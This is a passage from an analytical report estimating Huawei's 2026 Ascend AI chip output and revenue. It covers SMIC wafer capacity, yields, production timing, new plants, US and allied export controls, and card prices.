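Twice the defect density is not an extreme case. It would lower the yield of phone processors from 70% to 49% and of 950 dies from 35% to 12%. But the 910C's yield would be 3%, far below any published figure. The last two numbers in the bottom row are therefore too high to be realistic, even if N+3 is performing poorly.

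The middle row is probably the most relevant, as it assumes that leftover TSMC dies covered the 910Cs. If those dies had almost run out, the full mix is more relevant, though a 30% yield on the 910C would reduce its wafer count from 10,700 to about 8,100.

Whether SMIC has enough wafers depends on which capacity estimate is right. Nikkei Asia's low figure of under 20,000 wafers a month leaves at most about 5,000 for Ascend after phones and other customers. That is just enough for the 950s in the example, including packaging losses, if at least 31% of the dies work. The example assumes 35%, so there is almost no margin. If Huawei also needed SMIC's dies for the 910C, or if N+3 had twice as many defects, the supply of wafers would limit output.

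At 35,000 wafers a month, near the top of the likely range for early 2026, Ascend could have 20,000 of them, and a yield of 8% would be enough for all 1.07 million 950s. Patel and colleagues' estimate of 45,000 would leave even more for Ascend. At these levels, wafers would hardly limit Huawei unless N+3 yields were so low that Huawei would presumably have delayed the chip. Patel and colleagues' claim that SMIC had stopped being the bottleneck could therefore be true even with poor yields, but only if their high estimate of capacity is at least roughly right.

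### What the calculation leaves out

A 950 also seems to contain input/output dies, which handle connections to other chips. The purported photograph that Epoch AI examined appears to show them on either side of the compute dies. SMIC may make these dies on an older process, as chipmakers often do. If it makes them on N+3, they add to the number of wafers needed, but probably not by much. If each unit had two 100 mm² input/output dies (an arbitrary size), 750,000 950PRs would take about 250 more wafers a month.

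Selling partly defective dies could matter more. An AI processor contains many copies of the same computing core, so Huawei can turn off a faulty core and still sell the chip, perhaps as a cheaper model. Suppose Huawei could tolerate any defect in half of the die's area. The usable share of 950 dies would rise from 35% to about 59%, and making 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would take only about 1,500 wafers a month. Some published yields may already count such dies as usable, which might explain part of the gap between 20% and 40%.

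Real defects also tend to cluster. Several defects on one die ruin only that die, so large dies usually have higher yields than the formula predicts from the yield of small ones. This is another reason to think the example somewhat understates Ascend yields.

A die can be free of defects and still be too slow or use too much power. Ahmad and Wagner report that two of the three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030, a phone chip, could not hold their rated maximum speed, which suggests limits on heat, power or stability. An Ascend uses far more power, so Huawei may have to reject some dies that the formula counts as good, or sell them at lower speeds.

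The biggest omission is probably timing. The monthly figures spread production evenly over twelve months, but Reuters's sources expected full shipments of the 950PR only from the second half of 2026. If Huawei finishes nearly all 750,000 between July and December, SMIC has to process the wafers in about half the time, which doubles the requirement to around 5,000 wafers a month, or 6,200 with packaging losses. With those losses and only 5,000 wafers a month, Huawei would finish about 600,000. If JP Morgan's eight-month estimate is right, SMIC also had to start those wafers between November 2025 and April 2026, when N+3 was new and Huawei needed the same process for its phones.

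## Whether new plants can add output within 2026

Chinese companies are building chip plants quickly, but a plant can add to Huawei's 2026 output only if it was already processing Ascend wafers by about the end of April. That date follows from JP Morgan's estimate that a wafer started at SMIC takes eight months to become finished units. If the estimate is right, the units Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026.

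### The April deadline

JP Morgan's analysts estimated in late 2025 that a 910C takes about six months for making the wafer and two more for packaging and assembly, according to 3DTested, which credits a social media account for the figures. The 950 could take longer because N+3 probably needs more steps than N+2.

SMIC's eight months is one and a half to two times as long as TSMC takes when packaging is included. 3DTested gives 90 to 100 days for a 7nm-class wafer at TSMC, plus 30 to 60 days for advanced packaging. Tom's Hardware compared the eight months with about three at TSMC, but that figure seems to cover only the wafer.

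| | Making the wafer | Packaging | Last start for a unit finished in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 7nm class (JP Morgan) | 6 months | 2 months | end of April |
| TSMC, 7nm class (3DTested) | 90–100 days | 30–60 days | late July to early September |
| Chinese HBM (Epoch AI) | 5 months, including packaging | | end of July |

Memory makers could start wafers three months later than SMIC and still add to 2026 output, because Huawei can package HBM from a wafer that CXMT started in July with compute dies from a wafer that SMIC started in April. Extra wafers started in early summer could therefore have raised 2026 output only if they were for HBM.

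The long cycle may also explain why Xu saw few 950PRs on the market in September. If "mass production" in March meant that SMIC started wafers in volume that month, the first large batches would have been ready only in November, and only wafers started in March and April would count towards 2026. To reach the target of 750,000, SMIC would have had to start almost 19,000 wafers a month for the 950PR alone, using the earlier illustrative yield and packaging losses. That is nearly Nikkei Asia's figure for all of China's advanced output. Either SMIC started many of the wafers before March, or its cycle is shorter than JP Morgan thinks, or Huawei will miss the target by a lot.

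The lack of EUV machines explains only part of SMIC's long production cycle. TSMC also made its first 7nm chips without EUV, and 3DTested says TSMC's cycle was much shorter. SMIC may have fewer of the better DUV machines or less efficient plants, which would leave wafers waiting longer.

If waiting is the problem, SMIC could speed up some wafers at the expense of others. At 5,000 Ascend wafers a month and six months per wafer, about 30,000 are in production at any time. Cutting production time to five months would give a one-time gain of 5,000 wafers, enough for roughly 100,000 units at the example's 20 finished units per wafer. SMIC prioritized some wafers in this way in the second quarter, but Zhao did not say whether any of them were for Huawei.

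New packaging lines could add output even if they opened later in the year. If packaging takes two months, a line that opened by the end of October could still finish units in 2026, as long as Huawei had dies and memory waiting. Equipment may be less of an obstacle here. Epoch AI lists most of the tools for bonding, cutting and inspecting stacked dies as outside US export controls, and Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience.

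### SMIC's growth and the national targets

The national plan that Nikkei Asia reported in February would raise advanced output fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, within one to two years. Some of the newspaper's sources added that Beijing wanted another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce. (Tom's Hardware later gave the 2030 goal as half a million in total and attributed the plan to SMIC alone. TrendForce's summary describes a national plan that also involves Hua Hong and plants linked to Huawei.)

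Even the fastest version of this plan would add little to Ascend output in 2026. If production had risen steadily from late February to reach 100,000 wafers a month by the following February, China would have started about 13,000 extra wafers by the end of April. If Ascend got a quarter of them, again at 20 units per wafer, Huawei would gain fewer than 70,000 units.

SMIC's actual growth has been much slower. Its monthly capacity was 1.02 million 8-inch wafer equivalents in the third quarter of 2025, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*. Across all its processes, SMIC had added the equivalent of about 26,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers a month by the first quarter of 2026, and another 17,000 by the third quarter. The second increase came too late for this year's Ascend chips. Most of the first came in time, but estimates of capacity in early 2026 should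 already include it.

SMIC's capital expenditure fell from $1.84 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $1.09 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网财经. It had averaged $1.9 billion a quarter in the first three quarters of 2025, based on the total in Dolphin Research's notes. But SMIC also put $2.26 billion into unnamed associated companies during the second and third quarters of 2026. Some of its associates are investment funds, but others could be building plants, so the fall in capital expenditure is only weak evidence that expansion is slowing. Either way, equipment that SMIC bought in those quarters can't contribute to finished Ascends before 2027.

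SMIC seems to fill new lines almost as soon as it opens them. In August, Zhao expected third-quarter utilisation of about 95% even after counting newly added capacity, according to 第一财经's *中芯国际赵海军：三季度计入新增产能后的产能利用率预计维持在95%左右高位* (2026). In November, Zhao said the prevailing view in the industry was that a severe capacity shortage in 2027 would last until at least mid-2028, Ma reported. Such a long shortage would be surprising if China were about to increase its advanced output fivefold, although Zhao was talking about chipmaking in general.

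### Hua Hong and the plants linked to Huawei

Hua Hong's 7nm-class production has only just begun. The company was reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's AI chip work for Huawei, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). Huawei would first have to adapt its designs, because each foundry has its own chip layout rules. Any Ascend wafers that Hua Hong started in the second half of 2026 would become finished units in 2027, unless Hua Hong works much faster than SMIC.

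Most of Hua Hong's other expansion is irrelevant to Ascend. Its newest process in volume production at Wuxi is a 40nm process for low-power chips, according to *China specialty foundry Hua Hong Grace rides 40nm low-power process* (Li, 2026). *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes the next Wuxi plant as part of Hua Hong's "advanced" operations, but that plant will also use specialty processes.

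Plants dedicated to Huawei could matter more. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That made it the world's fourth-largest buyer, with a budget similar to SMIC's. In September 2025 they cited reporting that these plants could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. They believed that Huawei owned and ran the plants, but Tom's Hardware called the ownership unclear.

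The forecast now looks at least a year too early. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources said the Huawei-linked firms were still preparing to make advanced chips. In May, Tom's Hardware wrote that Huawei was still adding two dedicated plants, which may be among those Nikkei's sources named. There is no good evidence that any of these plants made Ascend dies in volume in time for 2026.

| Plant or company | Plan | Latest reported state | Source |
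|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong, 7nm line | several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 | early production | Reuters, via heise online |
| Hua Hong, Wuxi phase III | about 55,000 specialty wafers a month | not finished; production due by December 2027 | ChinaTechNews, September 2026 |
| PengXinWei | Huawei's chip development | research base and pilot lines | TrendForce, February 2026 |
| Dongguan Guangmao | chips more advanced than 10nm | preparing for production | TrendForce, February 2026 |
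| JHICC, a memory maker | trials of Chinese equipment and materials | working line used for tests | TrendForce, February 2026 |
| Two plants dedicated to Huawei | more output than SMIC's comparable lines | not fully operational | Tom's Hardware, May 2026 |

### The equipment China can still buy

The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. In December 2024 it restricted another 24 types of tool and blacklisted 140 more companies, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. announces new export controls against China's chip industry*. The Netherlands and Japan, which make many of the most important machines, have their own controls.

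Patel and colleagues argue that gaps between US, Dutch and Japanese export controls have let SMIC keep growing. Washington usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to adopt similar ones. Those governments often act six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to buy years' worth of tools. Neither country has matching rules on re-exports, so a machine can also reach China through a third country.

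The most important gap is probably in DUV lithography, a market dominated by the Dutch company ASML. Patel and colleagues wrote that China could still buy ASML's NXT:1980 series, which can make 7nm-class chips, and that even some SMIC plants could get these machines. 3DTested says SMIC can't freely buy one model in the series, the NXT:1980Di. Both can be right if the restriction applies only to SMIC's advanced plants. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce because, as TrendForce explained in August 2026, a chipmaker could order equipment through an unlisted plant for older chips and then move it within the group.

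Lithography machines are no use without the supporting equipment that SMIC has struggled to buy. 3DTested adds that even with plenty of NXT:1980Di machines, Chinese plants could need years to master quadruple patterning and reach decent yields.

### Rule changes in 2026

Washington proposed more restrictions in 2026 than it put into force. In April the Commerce Department wrote to American equipment makers to stop shipments to some of Hua Hong's plants, but FDD said it was unclear how many suppliers and plants this covered. The department also punished past violations, and almost every case involved goods sent to SMIC, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions. These cases are some evidence that the rules are enforced, but also that restricted goods often got through.

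Two other changes were less certain. The department planned to close loopholes for chipmaking machine components by the end of September, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The Affiliates Rule extends licence requirements to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Transport Topics' *US Tightens Export Controls on Chinese Subsidiaries*, but its future was still uncertain in May 2026, Kharon reported. The disputed ownership of the Huawei-linked plants matters under this rule, which would cover a plant that Huawei owned but not necessarily one that only worked for Huawei.

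The biggest proposal is the MATCH Act, which members of Congress introduced in April. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC and their subsidiaries, according to The Next Web. Immersion machines put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns, and SMIC needs them for its 7nm-class layers. The bill would also stop companies in allied countries from servicing machines already in Chinese plants. This could matter more than the sales ban, because lithography machines need regular maintenance to keep yields up.

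The bill was not yet law in early December. Its supporters planned to attach it to the annual defence act, but Congress was still negotiating the text, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), citing DIGITIMES. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Allies would have 150 days to align their rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026). Even if the bill became law in December, they would have until May 2027. The threat of a ban gives Chinese plants a reason to buy equipment early, as they did before previous rules took effect.

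### Chinese toolmakers

Chinese equipment could eventually make foreign controls less important. Patel and colleagues say that SiCarrier, a toolmaker Huawei helped create, has raised $2.8 billion, and that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment, both to use in its own plants and to take apart and copy. About thirty organisations around Huawei work on advanced lithography, according to American Affairs, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has set a goal of roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028.

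Lithography machines are the hardest equipment to replace. In November, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment said that Chinese chipmakers had used its "dry" lithography machines to help produce more than 10 million wafers, Ma reported. Dry machines print coarser patterns than immersion machines, so they can't print a 7nm chip's finest layers, but they could take over some coarser layers and free immersion machines for the fine ones. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine from a company tied to SiCarrier, but it doesn't plan to use such machines in production until 2027.

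### How fast output can grow after 2026

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's advanced capacity to rise by 15,000 wafers a month in 2026 and by another 20,000 in 2027. That growth is believable, even though their starting level looks too high. The 2026 increase would be about a third of the roughly 43,000 wafers a month that SMIC added across all its processes in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

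Others think China will struggle to produce AI chips in large numbers. Blablová and Rahman argued in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) that equipment controls make large volumes expensive. They put SMIC's 7nm yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC, and thought SMIC would need state support to cover the cost. According to Zafar, Morgan Stanley cut its forecast of SMIC's revenue from Huawei's AI chips by more than half because of low yields.

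Low yields are stronger evidence that Ascend chips will be expensive than that output will grow slowly, because SMIC can process more wafers and discard more dies if the government covers the losses. A lack of equipment is harder to overcome, because more spending can't quickly produce a substitute for a machine that no Chinese company makes. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many tools Chinese plants have stockpiled and can still import, and neither has good data on this.

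The national target of 100,000 wafers a month still looks too ambitious. If SMIC kept growing at its recent pace, adding 80,000 in two years would use nearly all of its new capacity, leaving almost none for power and memory chips, which it also lacks the capacity to make in sufficient numbers. Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked plants would have to supply much of the increase. If one of them started making Ascend wafers in volume in January 2027 and produced chips as quickly as SMIC does, its first finished units would arrive that September.

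## How far supply caps Huawei's 2026 revenue

The chip shortage limits how many Ascends Huawei can sell in 2026, and new plants can add almost nothing to that year's output. But the shortage also helps Huawei charge more for each chip, and its prices rose steeply during the year. If Huawei delivers a million units at 80,000 yuan each instead of 60,000, its revenue rises by a third without any extra wafers from SMIC.

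### Orders, deliveries and revenue

The $12 billion forecast was based on orders, but Huawei generally can't book revenue until the customer has control of the goods, even if the customer has paid in advance. For a supernode, that may not happen until Huawei has installed it and the customer has accepted it.

In a shortage, orders can therefore far exceed revenue. DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report that TrendForce relayed in September. At September's price, the cards would cost about $6 billion, half of Huawei's forecast for the year. But Huawei expected to supply the 950DT in volume only from around the end of 2026, so nearly all of the revenue would come in 2027.

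### What an Ascend costs

The best source on prices is Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026), which is based on three unnamed people and covers all three current models. Its prices are for cards, which combine the processor with memory and other components. A bare chip would cost less, and a server holding several cards would cost much more.

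The 50,000 to 70,000 yuan price range that RTHK carried in March seems to cover two versions of the 950PR. According to *Exclusive-Huawei’s new AI chip find favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, an online summary of the same Reuters story, the standard card cost about 50,000 yuan and a version with HBM cost 70,000.

| Date | Model | Price in yuan | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 910C | about 90,000 | board | Reuters |
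| January 2026 | 950PR | about 60,000 | card | Reuters |
| March 2026 | 950PR | 50,000–70,000 | card, two versions | RTHK |
| May 2026 | 950PR | up about 20% | "chip prices", no starting level | Tom's Hardware |
| July 2026 | 950DT | about 167,000–208,000 | card, worked back from the September rise | Reuters |
| September 2026 | 910C | above 110,000 | board | Reuters |
| September 2026 | 950PR | above 80,000 | card | Reuters |
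| September 2026 | 950DT | above 250,000 ($37,255) | card, indicated price | Reuters |

These figures are reasonably consistent. A 20% rise from 60,000 yuan would have put the 950PR at 72,000 in May, before it rose to more than 80,000 in September. The 950DT's price rose by 20% to 50% in two months, depending on contract terms. *Huawei raised prices for its most powerful AI chip by 60%*, a second-hand account of a Bloomberg report, gives a larger increase over the whole summer, presumably for the same chip. Both increases could be right if they are measured from different dates. Epoch AI's assumption of about $20,000 for a 950DT now looks far too low.

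Reuters's sources blamed the price increases on the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market at several times the price elsewhere. Bloomberg's sources said that demand exceeded supply, which let Huawei raise its prices. Bloomberg's explanation seems better for the 910C, whose price rose by more than a fifth although Huawei had probably bought most of the HBM for it before the end of 2024. If the standard 950PR really contains no HBM, HBM costs can't directly explain its price rise either, though ordinary memory has also become more expensive.

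Memory costs could account for the entire increase in the 950DT's price, which rose by between about $6,000 and $12,000 per card in two months. At the Shenzhen broker's price, the HBM in each card costs about $16,000, compared with perhaps $2,000 a year earlier. Huawei would pay that much only for smuggled HBM, and Chinese stacks may be cheaper. Still, much of the extra revenue from the 950DT probably goes to memory suppliers and smugglers. Higher memory costs reduce Huawei's profit, but they reduce its revenue only if customers refuse to pay the higher prices.

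### What $12 billion requires

At the March prices, Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs would bring in $5.2 billion to $7.2 billion, leaving $4.8 billion to $6.8 billion of the $12 billion forecast for other models. Spread over the other 750,000 units in Epoch AI's estimate, that is only $6,300 to $9,100 each. A 910C already cost about $13,000 in January, and a 950DT costs far more. Huawei can therefore reach $12 billion with far fewer than 1.5 million units.

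(This calculation converts 50,000 yuan to $6,900, as the online summary did in March. Reuters's September conversion implies a stronger yuan, at 6.71 to the dollar, which would raise the first range to $5.6 billion to $7.8 billion. The calculations below use the September rate.)

The *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units is hard to reconcile with the $12 billion revenue forecast. Even if every unit were a 950PR at January's price of 60,000 yuan, 1.5 million would bring in $13.4 billion. Huawei may have made the two forecasts at different times, or the 1.5 million may include chips that it planned to use itself or deliver after 2026.

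A plan without the 950DT fits the forecast much better. At January's prices, 750,000 950PRs and the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in $12.5 billion. The match could be a coincidence, since the 910C figure is Epoch AI's and not Huawei's. But Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in the fourth quarter, so it would make sense for the company to leave the chip mostly out of a 2026 forecast.

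The table below shows what happens to revenue if deliveries fall short. The "early prices" are the January prices for the 950PR and 910C and the lowest July price for the 950DT.

| Units delivered in 2026 | Total units | Revenue at early prices | Revenue at September prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's full estimate | 1.5 million | $20.4 billion | $27.9 billion |
| A third fewer of every model | 1 million | $13.6 billion | $18.6 billion |
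| No 950DTs, everything else on target | 1.18 million | $12.5 billion | $16.0 billion |
| No 950DTs, and a third fewer of the others | 790,000 | $8.3 billion | $10.7 billion |

A shortfall of a third combined with a delay of the 950DT into 2027 would keep Huawei below $12 billion, even if every customer paid September's prices. Neither would do so alone. If both happened and every customer paid those prices, the price rises would recover more than half, but not all, of the revenue lost to the missing 950PRs and 910Cs. The two upper rows are mainly useful for showing how much the 950DT matters, because Huawei is unlikely to deliver more than a few 950DTs in 2026.

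A 950DT sells for about three times as much as a 950PR and contains the same two compute dies. If Huawei lacks the HBM for 100,000 950DTs and uses their dies in 950PRs instead, it delivers as many units but loses about $2.5 billion in revenue at September's prices. An HBM shortage can therefore limit revenue even when dies limit the number of units. The shortage would reduce profit much less, because Huawei would also avoid buying the HBM.

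Because of the 950DT's high price, deliveries in the last weeks of the year also have an unusually large effect on 2026 revenue. If Huawei delivered just 30,000 before the end of December, they would add about $1.1 billion.

### Why revenue could be lower than the prices suggest

The table lists Huawei's asking prices, and large customers may pay less. An October commentary in Huxiu makes the same point about the quotes Reuters reported. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders by the spring, before most of the price increases. If those contracts fixed the price, September's prices apply only to newer orders.

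Huawei's 2025 revenue provides a rough check on the quotes. The research firm IDC counted 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped that year, according to Tencent Technology's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). Dividing Huawei's $7.5 billion in AI chip revenue by that number gives about $9,200 per card. This suggests that the revenue figure mostly covers cards, since whole servers and supernodes would presumably have pushed the average well above the price of a card.

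It also suggests that Huawei receives less than it quotes. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei made 653,000 910Cs in 2025. At 90,000 yuan each, those alone would have brought in more than $8 billion. Huawei may have given discounts or charged less in 2025 than in January 2026. The quotes may also include China's 13% value-added tax, which is not revenue. Or Patel and colleagues' count may be too high or include chips that Huawei kept. Whatever the reason, it seems sensible to take 10% to 15% off revenue calculated from quoted prices.

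Delivery delays could reduce Huawei's 2026 revenue more than discounts would. Reuters's sources expected full shipments of the 950PR in the second half of the year. If Huawei delivered 750,000 cards evenly over those six months at 70,000 yuan each, a one-month delay would push about $1.3 billion of revenue into 2027. The amount would be larger if output were still rising in December, which is likely given SMIC's long cycle time.

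Huawei also uses some Ascends itself. When it installs a chip in its own cloud, it earns rental income over several years instead of booking the price of a card at once. Tencent Technology reported that Huawei's cloud revenue fell 3.5% in 2025 to 32.2 billion yuan, or about $4.8 billion. Huawei planned to sell time on Ascend 950 clusters from the end of September, so it must have kept at least some of the new chips.

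Huawei probably already allowed for limited supply in its $12 billion forecast, though, so subtracting the whole shortage from that figure would be a mistake. Revenue should fall below the forecast only if the shortage is worse than Huawei expected in the spring, and price increases since then tend to raise revenue.

### Shipments and sales since the summer

The most useful later figure for total volume comes from Tencent Technology, which wrote in September that, according to industry information, a single Chinese supplier might ship more than a million AI cards in 2026. It didn't name the supplier, but it almost certainly meant Huawei, since no other Chinese company shipped even 300,000 in 2025. A million is above IDC's 2025 count but well below Epoch AI's 1.5 million. It is close to what Huawei could deliver if it shipped few 950DTs and fell modestly short on 950PRs.

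Huawei's count of supernodes is more concrete but covers only part of its sales. If customers installed about 700 in the year to September, each with 384 910Cs, the cards would be worth roughly $4 billion at 2026 prices, though some of that revenue belongs to late 2025. It is also unclear which supernodes Huawei counted. TechNode attributed the total of more than 1,000 to the 910C, while 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, reported that Wang Tao, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave it as the total for all Ascend supernodes. If the total includes Ascend 950 supernodes, it could represent more chips, because one that Huawei displayed in July had 1,024 cards.

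In mid-November, 中财网's *昇腾960超节点提前量产 芯模协同加速国产AI算力突围* (2026), a short item on an investor site, reported that brokers put supernode deliveries in the range of a thousand, almost the same count as two months earlier. The brokers were probably repeating Huawei's September figure, so this is little evidence of what Huawei shipped in the autumn.

In September, Xu said technicians were already setting up and testing a much larger system, a cluster of 256,000 cards built from Ascend 950 supernodes, according to Jiemian News's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), a transcript carried by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If the cards were all 950PRs at 80,000 yuan each, they would be worth about $3 billion. If they were all 950DTs, they would be worth more than $9 billion.

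Huawei had most likely installed only part of the cluster at the time, since Xu said that the supply of 950PRs was small and that testing of the 950DT wasn't finished. Huawei may instead have finished many 950s but kept them for a cluster of its own, which would explain why few had reached the market. In that case, Huawei's output would be higher than its sales suggest, and an estimate of its chip revenue based on output would be too high. Xu didn't say who owned the cluster.

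Exports add very little. Xu said that a few countries badly needed Ascends and that Huawei had supplied some, but in very small numbers.

Xu also said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, going by the data Huawei could collect. This is weak evidence that Huawei was on course for $12 billion, because Nvidia was selling so little there that Huawei could have passed it and still missed that forecast by billions of dollars. Nvidia had finally shipped some H200s under its American licence, but they made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to the October commentary in Huxiu. That is less than $900 million.

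Huawei does not seem to have cut phone production much to make more Ascends. On 29 September, Huawei executive Richard Yu told international journalists that China's advanced chipmaking capacity still fell short of demand and that Ascend and phones relied on the same capacity. He added that Huawei had enough for the phones it planned to ship.

Huawei's annual results may not show clearly whether Ascend revenue reached $12 billion. In 2025 the ICT infrastructure business, which presumably includes most Ascend sales, had revenue of 375 billion yuan. Ascend's $7.5 billion was about a seventh of that. An increase of $4.5 billion would raise the division's revenue by around 8%, and a good or bad year for telecoms equipment could easily hide a change of that size.

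### A rough estimate for the year

If Huawei delivers a million units in 2026 (570,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs), they would be worth $12.4 billion at prices midway between January's and September's. Subtracting 10% to 15% for the gap between quoted prices and revenue leaves $10.5 billion to $11.1 billion. If Huawei delivers 800,000 units (450,000 950PRs and 350,000 910Cs), the same calculation gives $8.4 billion to $8.9 billion.

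About $11 billion therefore seems a reasonable central guess, with a range of perhaps $8 billion to $13 billion. To reach $12 billion on these assumptions, Huawei needs to deliver roughly 1.1 million units, or a million units plus about 40,000 950DTs before the end of December.
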